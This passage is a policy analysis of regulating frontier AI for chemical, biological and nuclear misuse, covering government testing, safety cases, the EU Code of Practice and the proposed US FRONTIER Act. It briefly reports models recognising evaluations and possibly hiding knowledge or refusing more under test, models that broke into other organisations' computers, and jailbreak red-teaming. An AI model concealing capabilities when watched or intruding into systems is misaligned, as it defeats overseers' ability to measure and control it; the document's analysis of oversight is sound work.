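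That plan would improve on current practice, because a published result from a common tester is much harder to explain away than a vague safety framework. Anyone can understand "All 1,000 requests got through". But like the state transparency laws, the plan relies on embarrassing developers. OpenAI's test would also become compulsory only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", with no date set. Congress could therefore override the state laws years before the federal test existed, unless it made the override conditional on the test.

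Sexton argues that a model that fails evaluation should stay off the market, as an unsafe drug or car would. He acknowledges that government agencies can take years to make decisions, while developers release new models every few months, and that a president could abuse the power to block a release. On the risk of abuse, he argues that the White House already has that power in practice, since it suspended access to an Anthropic model in June 2026 without a systematic evaluation. A published standard would at least give a company a basis for appeal. To limit the damage from mistakes, he wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible.

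A pass mark also requires a test large enough to be fair. Suppose products may let through at most 5% of dangerous requests, and a company's product really lets through 4%. If the tester makes 100 attempts, the product will fail by chance about one time in five. With 1,000 attempts, it will fail about one time in twenty. Some unsafe products will also pass by chance, and their developers could then advertise the government's approval.

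Cantwell's principles differ in requiring continuous testing against standards that NIST would write. Tests that end at release miss later changes to safeguards. Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards when the model was already on sale, and a test before launch would have measured the stricter version. OpenAI's plan calls for fresh tests of some later model versions, but a company can loosen a filter without changing the model. The principles do not yet include legislative text, and a committee aide said that later negotiations would settle the penalties, which could be civil or criminal. Until then, it is impossible to know whether developers would have to pass the tests or only respond to the results.

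### Whether a common exam would make safeguards equal

A common evaluation would most easily fix the differences in developers' baselines, since a regulator could choose one baseline for everyone. Government testing would also help with nuclear weapons, because testers with security clearance could use the classified expertise that OpenAI lacks. Cantwell's aide gave biological and nuclear weapons as examples of where testing might need national security expertise.

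The evaluation would have to test the safeguards too. If it measured only what a model can do with its refusals removed, Alder and Birch would get the same score, because their models are equally capable. The government could use that score to identify which models need safeguards, but each company would still decide how much protection to provide.

How hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities can matter as much as the questions they ask. If a model answers a difficult question correctly 30% of the time, a tester who asks it ten times has a 97% chance of seeing the right answer at least once. If the regulator's threshold were 50%, the model would fall below it when asked once and above it when asked ten times. The higher figure overstates the danger if a real user could not tell which answer was right, so regulators would have to choose a method that suits the threat scenario.

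An outside tester could put the same effort into testing every company's model, but only if the law gave it the right kind of access. Without a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the tester might mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. The Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand the model's weights, which would probably be enough. OpenAI's plan does not specify what developers would have to hand over.

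Test results are harder to trust when a model recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Those tests looked for misbehaviour by the model, not knowledge of weapons, and a model may notice a test without changing its answers. But a model that refused more often when it suspected a test would make its safeguards look better than they were, and one that hid its knowledge would look less dangerous than it was. Filters are less vulnerable to this problem because they are separate programs that only block dangerous content, so they have less opportunity to behave differently during a test. Testers can also copy the wording of real users' requests to make tests look more like ordinary use.

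Secrecy raises a different fairness problem. Testers have good reason to keep CBRN questions secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models on them. But the White House kept its whole framework private, including the criteria. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know which companies were covered or how the government reached its conclusions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' warning that officials might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start". Developers that have seen the criteria can prepare for them, which puts start-ups that have not seen them at a disadvantage.

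Officials could avoid most of this without revealing anything dangerous. A CBRN regulator could publish the threat scenarios in general terms, the number of questions and attempts, the scoring method and each company's result, while keeping the questions secret. Someone outside the agency should also check the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order because the director of the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody is in a position to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money.

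Money is the most immediate obstacle. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million in August, and ABC News put it at $10 million in November. Either amount is far too small for this job. A trial like the one in Massachusetts takes nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone attends. Paying them $20 an hour would use almost 5% of a $10 million budget, before laboratory and staff costs. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

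An uplift trial takes too long to fit into a 30-day review, even with more money. The Massachusetts trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results came out six months after the last session. Testing before release will therefore have to rely on question sets and attacks on the safeguards. The government could run uplift trials separately, perhaps once a year, to check whether high scores on its questions still predict real help in the laboratory.

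A small budget would do the most damage under OpenAI's plan. If CAISI could complete ten evaluations a year on time and developers released fifteen covered models, five would reach the public without a government test. Developers would also have a reason to lobby against funding for the agency. Without the deadline, however, an understaffed agency could hold up a careful company's product for months while foreign rivals sold theirs. Congress could reduce both risks by charging every covered developer a fee for each evaluation, much as drug companies pay towards the review of new medicines in the United States. The number of testers could then grow with the number of models.

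## Required safety cases and the European Code of Practice

Under mandatory evaluation, officials choose the questions and the pass mark, and if they choose badly, a dangerous product can reach the public. A government could instead make the developer show that its product is safe enough, and have a regulator look for flaws in the argument. Engineers call this written argument a safety case. The European Union already requires something close to one for CBRN misuse, although it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

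### What a safety case is

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In the simplest safety case for an AI model, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. Once a model can give such help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

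A test score is only one piece of evidence in a safety case. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in a test, the developer still has to explain why the other 1% is tolerable and show that the test requests resemble those of real attackers. A checklist is also insufficient, because a developer could install every safeguard on it while attackers used a route that nobody had listed.

A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. This matters for biological weapons because the evidence is often inconclusive, as it was after the Massachusetts trial. A regulator that had to prove danger could then do nothing, but under a safety case the developer would have to add safeguards or wait. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this is also more efficient, because frontier developers have most of the expertise and would find some of it hard to pass on even if a law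 required them to share information.

Britain developed much of the practice of using safety cases in older industries. Its nuclear operators must justify a plant's safety throughout its life and review the whole case about every ten years. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators identify the major hazards on each platform and show a regulator how they control them, instead of relying on detailed rules about equipment. He also wanted to take responsibility for offshore safety away from the government department that promoted oil production.

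The British rail industry learned a similar lesson about who should approve safety cases. When it adopted them in 1994, Railtrack, which owned the track and charged train operators to use it, approved the operators' cases. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people in 1999, the government made the safety regulator responsible for approving them.

### A safety case for biological misuse

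*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is a template safety case for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The following case for Alder's model uses the same structure with simpler, invented numbers.

Alder's top claim is that its model will cause no more than 0.005 extra successful biological attacks a year, or one every 200 years. Alder expects 200 malicious attempts a year, counting one person's whole project as a single attempt even if it involves hundreds of requests. It estimates that 5% of attempts get past its safeguards, and that the model raises the chance of success of each of these by 0.1 percentage points. That gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 100 years, which is twice the claimed limit.

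The calculation depends on several smaller claims, and a reviewer can challenge each one.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices gain enough help to matter | Specialists test the model with its refusals removed | A few specialists can't represent every expert |
| People make at most 200 attempts a year | Account monitoring and the judgement of security experts | Careful attackers hide their purpose |
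| At most 5% get past the safeguards | Paid testers try to defeat them | Someone may publish a universal jailbreak after release |
| Each of those gains at most 0.1 points | Question sets and laboratory trials | The trials were small and used older models |
| The safeguards stay as strong as they were in the tests | Regular retesting and a promise to fix faults | Alder may loosen its filter to please customers |

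Alder has to answer each rebuttal with better evidence or a more cautious number. To deal with jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues would have the developer keep testing after release and correct any problem within a month, restricting access to the model if necessary. In their simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to use it. A month would be too slow for an attack that needed only a few answers from the model, and Clymer and colleagues leave that kind of threat as an open question.

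Under their template, the developer also tries to make the testers as skilled and motivated as real attackers. It hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large sums if they succeed, and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

### Bringing the risk under the limit

Alder can reduce any of its three numbers.

| Change | Calculation | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|
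| None | 200 × 5% × 0.1% | 0.0100 |
| A better filter | 200 × 2% × 0.1% | 0.0040 |
| Identity checks that deter attackers | 90 × 5% × 0.1% | 0.0045 |
| Less detailed answers about virology | 200 × 5% × 0.04% | 0.0040 |
| A smaller improvement in all three | 150 × 4% × 0.08% | 0.0048 |

Suppose Alder chooses the better filter, and testers get past it in 8 of 400 attempts. That is 2%, but by the usual statistical standard the true rate could be as high as 3.9%, which would put the risk at 0.0078. If testers made 4,000 attempts and succeeded 80 times, the upper end would be just under 2.5%, which would put the risk just under the limit. At an hour per attempt, 4,000 attempts would take more hours than testers spent attacking Anthropic's 2025 filters. Hour-long attempts would also be a poor substitute for those of a determined attacker, who might spend weeks.

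Clymer and colleagues therefore treat safeguards as delaying attackers rather than stopping some and letting others through. They estimate the extra risk as *a* × *D* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀), where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, and *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the average chances of success with and without the AI model. These averages depend on how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

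For example, a novice who needs 100 answers and can get two a day from an unprotected model takes 50 days. If getting around the safeguards adds 70 days, the total is 120. Suppose 40 out of 200 novices would persist for 50 days but only 4 would persist for 120. The safeguards then stop nine-tenths of the people who would have got all the answers, even though every request could eventually get through.

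### An equal limit for a larger rival

Cedar, a larger developer, sells an equally capable model and attracts 2,000 malicious attempts a year, ten times as many as Alder. To stay within 0.005 successes a year, Cedar can let through only one attempt in 400, compared with one in 40 for Alder. Cedar therefore needs stronger safeguards to keep residual risk at the same level. With safeguards no stronger than Alder's, it would add 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years.

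Cedar could reasonably object that the rule penalizes it for being popular. Ten companies of Alder's size could each let through one attempt in 40 and together add 0.05 successes, the same amount the limit forbids Cedar to add alone. A limit on each company doesn't cap the total, so a regulator concerned with the public's risk would have to lower the limit as companies enter the market. And if attackers moved from Cedar to Alder, Alder would have to raise its estimate of 200 attempts.

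Birch has no filter, so every attempt gets through and the company adds 0.2 successes a year, 40 times the limit. If all three companies had to meet the same limit, Birch could no longer save money by skipping safeguards.

### Numbers that nobody can measure

The 0.1-point increase is the weakest part of such a calculation. If a model doubled a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about 300 times as many as the Massachusetts trial had. The estimate of the increase therefore has to come from expert judgement, which is also the only evidence in Clymer and colleagues' template for the inputs to its risk model.

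Errors in Alder's three numbers multiply. If each number could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.0004 to 0.27. A developer that wanted to pass could choose slightly optimistic values for all three, and a reviewer would struggle to show that any of them was wrong. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can replace these with cautious ones. They also warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

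The calculation is more reliable for comparing safeguards. Reducing the share of attempts that get through from 5% to 2% cuts the risk by 60%, whatever the other two numbers are. A regulator could set the same uplift figure for all equally capable models, so that developers could not compete by assuming lower figures.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article, gives the usual threshold as 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models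 against theft.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers can use their adherence to the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though according to the Code itself this is not conclusive evidence. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the process for the most capable models.

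The developer starts by identifying risks. Every signatory has to assess four of them: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to making or using CBRN weapons, and significantly increasing the harm they could do. The developer writes scenarios for each risk, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may give a number, as Alder did, or only a word such as "moderate".

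It must also divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds seem to qualify. But if critics are right that nobody can tell what result would meet CB-2, that tier may not be measurable enough. The Code treats CBRN as a single risk, so it is unclear whether OpenAI, whose framework has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, would need separate tiers for them.

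The developer then describes which safeguards each tier requires and how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers defeat its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It can add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment.

Before release, the developer sets all this out in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the evaluation results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials don't have to rely on examples the developer picked.

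A developer that uses no outside evaluators before releasing a model must justify this in its report on one of two permitted grounds. After release, developers normally have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

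The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification. If a deliberate change to the model would do this, the developer must update the report before releasing the change. The Code counts versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so a company that substantially loosened its biology filter would probably have to redo its assessment before releasing the new version.

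### How close the Code comes to a required safety case

The Model Report is a safety case in most respects, because the developer has to make the argument, support it with evidence and explain what would defeat it. A British offshore operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, but a signatory can release a model without the AI Office's acceptance, as long as it has submitted its report by then. The signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report with the main justification.

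The developer also sets the acceptable level of risk. Alder could choose 0.005 extra successes a year and Birch 0.2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers have to define their criteria in advance, which prevents them from freely adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This is useful, but a developer can still update its framework if it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

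Birch would still find it much harder to do without a filter in Europe than in California. The Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and a model whose refusals fail on all 1,000 test requests can hardly meet that standard. Frameworks must also be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice. If Alder and Cedar show that filters work at a reasonable cost, Birch will have trouble explaining why its framework leaves them out. The standard can therefore rise as the best developers improve, without officials having to set a number.

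The Code does, however, exempt a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. There is little point in guarding weights when better ones are publicly available, but by publishing a stronger model's weights, a careless developer could end everyone else's duty under the Code to secure weaker models.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers CBRN. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on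 the list either.

Signing the code doesn't guarantee good practice. Mistral and xAI both signed early, and both received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers in 2026. The reviewers collected their evidence before the AI Office could enforce anything, so the companies may have had more reason to improve since then.

Companies that refuse to sign the code have the same duties under the AI Act as signatories for any covered model on the European market, but they must show compliance another way. Refusing to sign therefore gives Meta no legal right to weaker safeguards. The Commission says signatories will face less paperwork and be trusted more. Meta might still gain an advantage if the AI Office found an unfamiliar compliance method harder to assess, or be at a disadvantage if officials examined it more closely.

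### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the average penalty would be €150 million, compared with $250,000 for one violation of SB 53 at the same chance of detection.

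The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes private discussions with developers, called "technical compliance dialogues", as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The office had already been holding these dialogues for a year, and planned to use its formal powers only where discussion was not enough.

Within weeks, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said officials wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs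 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. All three are directly relevant to CBRN safeguards. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

The most serious cases so far concern models that broke into other organisations' computers. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

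In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine or recall appears to have followed, and none of the known cases involves biological or chemical weapons. The AI Office appears to have acted faster than California's Attorney General, but it has not yet shown that it would punish a company for weak CBRN safeguards.

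The investigation may also expose a limit in the law. Constantin writes that lawyers told reporters the Act's exemption for research also covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office may have little power over a model that a company has built but not released, even one that could help a terrorist if its weights were stolen.

### Who can find the holes in the argument

A developer writes a safety case to win approval, so it has strong reason to collect supporting evidence and little reason to look for flaws that could prevent approval. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must already be safe. He recommended calling such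 documents "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for danger.

An AI company could wrongly conclude that its models are safe because nobody has yet used them in a biological attack. The Code gives some protection against this by requiring developers to state what would invalidate their justification, but developers write that statement themselves. A regulator could require them to pay outsiders who find errors in the argument, as companies already pay people who find jailbreaks.

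Reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument. The argument for putting the burden on developers is that they know the most about their models, but this also means officials may not notice what a report leaves out. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If ten developers each released four covered models a year, the unit would have nearly one person for every report. That might be workable, but few of the 36 are likely to be specialists in biological weapons, and the unit also has three other risks to assess.

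The Commission can get help from a scientific panel of independent experts that it appointed in June 2026. The panel has already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. But on 23 November it was still working out the scope of its first CBRN work, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, Uuk reports. The AI Office can already demand access to a model and repeat a company's tests. If it did this for even a few randomly chosen Model Reports a year, every developer would have to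 allow for the chance that the Office would check its numbers.

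## Independent verification under the proposed FRONTIER Act

The EU's AI Office has a unit of 36 people, which can check only some of what developers tell it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give much of the work of checking developers to private experts. The largest developers would each have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate.

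That judgement goes further than the compliance audit Illinois will require. An auditor there would fault Alder because its filter failed for three days, but not Birch, which never promised a filter. An IVO would have to decide whether the 10,000 dangerous requests Birch lets through each year are acceptable.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, requires both checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

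### Three tiers of developer

The Act would assign duties to developers in three tiers based on size, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. All three tiers cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California uses. The revenue and spending figures are totals over three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
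|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A public safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A start-up that had raised and spent billions but sold little would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, although its revenue would fall below California's threshold of $500 million a year.

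Large developers' frameworks would cover much the same matters as under SB 53. The main addition is a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. These requirements could do more than anything else in the bill to give developers the same duty. If the Under Secretary required every framework to include monitoring of biology conversations when a model can help novices, Birch could no longer rely on refusals alone. But the bill only tells the Under Secretary to address each of the listed matters, so the requirements could also be little more than a list of topics. The duty to publish a framework also refers to the bill's own list and not to the Under Secretary's requirements, so a developer could argue that violating those requirements carries no fine.

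The yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including its ban on tying the auditor's fee to the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, with the same minimum amount of harm. Where the states refer to "expert-level" help with a CBRN weapon, the bill refers to help "that is not publicly available", so a developer couldn't argue that only help useful to an expert counts. It still excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form. Theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, which would fix one of SB 53's weaknesses. An incident in which someone got real help with a pathogen but was arrested before using it still wouldn't seem to count.

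### How an IVO would work

To apply for a licence, an organisation would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date, recommend corrections and check that developers had made them. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, could advise on these decisions.

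Once hired, the IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, and would cover models the company used only internally. Suppose an IVO concludes that Birch needs a biology filter. The steps would run as follows:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to Birch and the Under Secretary at the same time |
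| 14 | Birch tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
| 30 | Birch sends the government the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

The IVO would sometimes have to act before six months had passed. If a developer received a favourable report and then loosened its biology filter, as Anthropic did in August 2026, the IVO would have to consider whether its earlier finding still held. If it decided the finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, to check a previous IVO's findings or to see whether a developer had made the recommended corrections.

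The duty to hire an IVO has no firm starting date. It begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. An administration that disliked the scheme, or lacked the staff to review applications, could postpone it indefinitely.

### Whether Birch would have to build the filter

The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying the IVO access, ignoring its report, failing to publish the report, or misleading the government in the developer's own reply. The list doesn't include refusing a recommended correction or leaving the risk at an unacceptable level, so a developer probably could not be fined for either.

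Some of the wording suggests a stronger duty. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations" and requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that requirement appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it may refer to an IVO's own mistakes. Another passage suggests otherwise, because it protects an IVO's licence if the IVO recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them. The drafters evidently expected some developers to refuse but attached no penalty to refusal.

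Birch could therefore reply that it intends to do nothing, and the IVO would write that this is inadequate. This would be a test-and-respond rule like OpenAI's plan for CAISI, except that a qualified outsider would judge the response. The published opinion could hurt Birch. A bank might hesitate to buy from a company whose own verifier had called its safeguards inadequate, and anyone who sued Birch after an attack would quote the opinion in court. Still, Birch would keep whatever business it gains by having no filter. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that makes it a violation to leave a deficiency uncorrected after the IVO's second opinion, with a right of appeal to the Under Secretary.

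The penalties that do exist are larger than state penalties because they accumulate. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so refusing to hire an IVO for a year could cost $365 million. That is about 22% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large, but 1.8% for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum is 3%. The government would almost certainly detect a refusal, since it would notice that no report had arrived. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which would matter more to a rich company than the fine.

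### Emergency orders

The bill's only direct way to force a developer to add a safeguard is an emergency order. If an IVO decided that a model fell short in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A narrow restriction could let Birch keep selling its model but bar the model from answering biology questions until it had a working filter.

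The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Birch would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. Birch would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. If Birch asked for a hearing on day 10 and the decision came on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

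A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the current facts. Violating either type of order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so Birch couldn't avoid an order by releasing a slightly altered version.

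Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could lose a month and a half of sales without a judge considering the evidence, though the Secretary could not repeat a provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

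The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk. Under a literal reading, a model that could help a novice today might qualify even if nobody was planning an attack. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, but the Secretary would decide first and wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

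The bill would also make these orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the White House had given that reason when it suspended access to an Anthropic model in June 2026, this law would have required a written order, notice to Congress within three days and eventually a court review.

### What counts as adequate

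An IVO would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Drug regulators make a similar comparison, but a drug's dangers fall mainly on the patients who hope to benefit from it, whereas a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model.

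The standard also compares the wrong quantities. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each produce $5 billion in benefits a year. As in the safety-case example, Alder's filter limits its model to 0.005 extra successful attacks a year, while Birch's model adds 0.2. One IVO estimates the cost of an attack at $10 billion and another at $100 billion. The table shows each model's expected annual harm under both estimates.

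| | First IVO: $10 billion per attack | Second IVO: $100 billion per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $50 million | $500 million |
| Birch | $2 billion | $20 billion |

Both IVOs would approve Alder. The first would also approve Birch, because $5 billion is more than $2 billion, but the second would not. So two honest verifiers with different assumptions could hold two developers to very different CBRN safeguards, and nobody has good enough data to prove either wrong.

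The first IVO's approval of Birch would be hard to defend even using that IVO's own figures. A filter costing $3 million a year would prevent $1.95 billion of expected harm, but Birch could pass without it because the model as a whole does more good than harm. This standard therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

A better standard would require any further safeguard that would prevent more harm than it costs. Both IVOs would then tell Birch to build the filter, and so would a third whose estimate of the danger was 500 times lower than the first's. This test is much less sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure. An IVO might read the bill's definition this way, but the wording doesn't require it.

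The Under Secretary could make verifiers' assessments more consistent. The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, which could specify the threat scenarios, the assumed cost of an attack and the number of attempts to defeat a filter. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments, so that Alder's IVO assessed Birch and Birch's assessed Alder. If the two IVOs reached different conclusions about the same developer, the government would know that the difference came from the verifiers.

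The bill deliberately allows some variety in methods. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praises it for setting one public standard while letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods. Variety helps verifiers find jailbreaks, because a new technique can expose a flaw that older ones missed. It is harder to justify in deciding how much risk is acceptable, since a developer could then choose the verifier that accepts the most.

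### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The developer would hire its own IVO and presumably pay it. There may be only a few very large developers, so each would be an important customer. An IVO with two clients would lose half its income if one left. The bill requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry, but most of its income would come from that industry.

Birch might interview two IVOs, learn that one would insist on a filter, and hire the other. Alder would then have a reason to switch to the lenient IVO too, and the competition that used to weaken safeguards would weaken verification. The July text sets no minimum term for an IVO's contract and does not require a developer to explain why it changed verifiers. The IVO section also does not repeat the compliance audit's ban on tying fees to results, although the Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules and could include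 such a ban.

The threat of losing a licence, by contrast, pushes IVOs to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if models that an IVO verified fail the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. An IVO worried about revocation would therefore recommend too much. But a CBRN safeguard can be weak for years without visible consequences. Even at Birch's rate of one extra successful attack every five years on average, there is a 37% chance of none in a given five-year period. A lenient IVO could keep its licence and clients throughout, unless the Under Secretary ordered another assessment.

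Lawsuits would put little additional pressure on IVOs to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly missed an obvious flaw in Birch's safeguards would owe the victims nothing. Some protection makes sense because no small company could pay the damages from a pandemic, and few would enter the business if one mistake could ruin them. A cap on damages would also solve that problem, while still giving IVOs some reason to be careful.

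Governments can also take the choice of verifier away from the company. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk of a biological attack.

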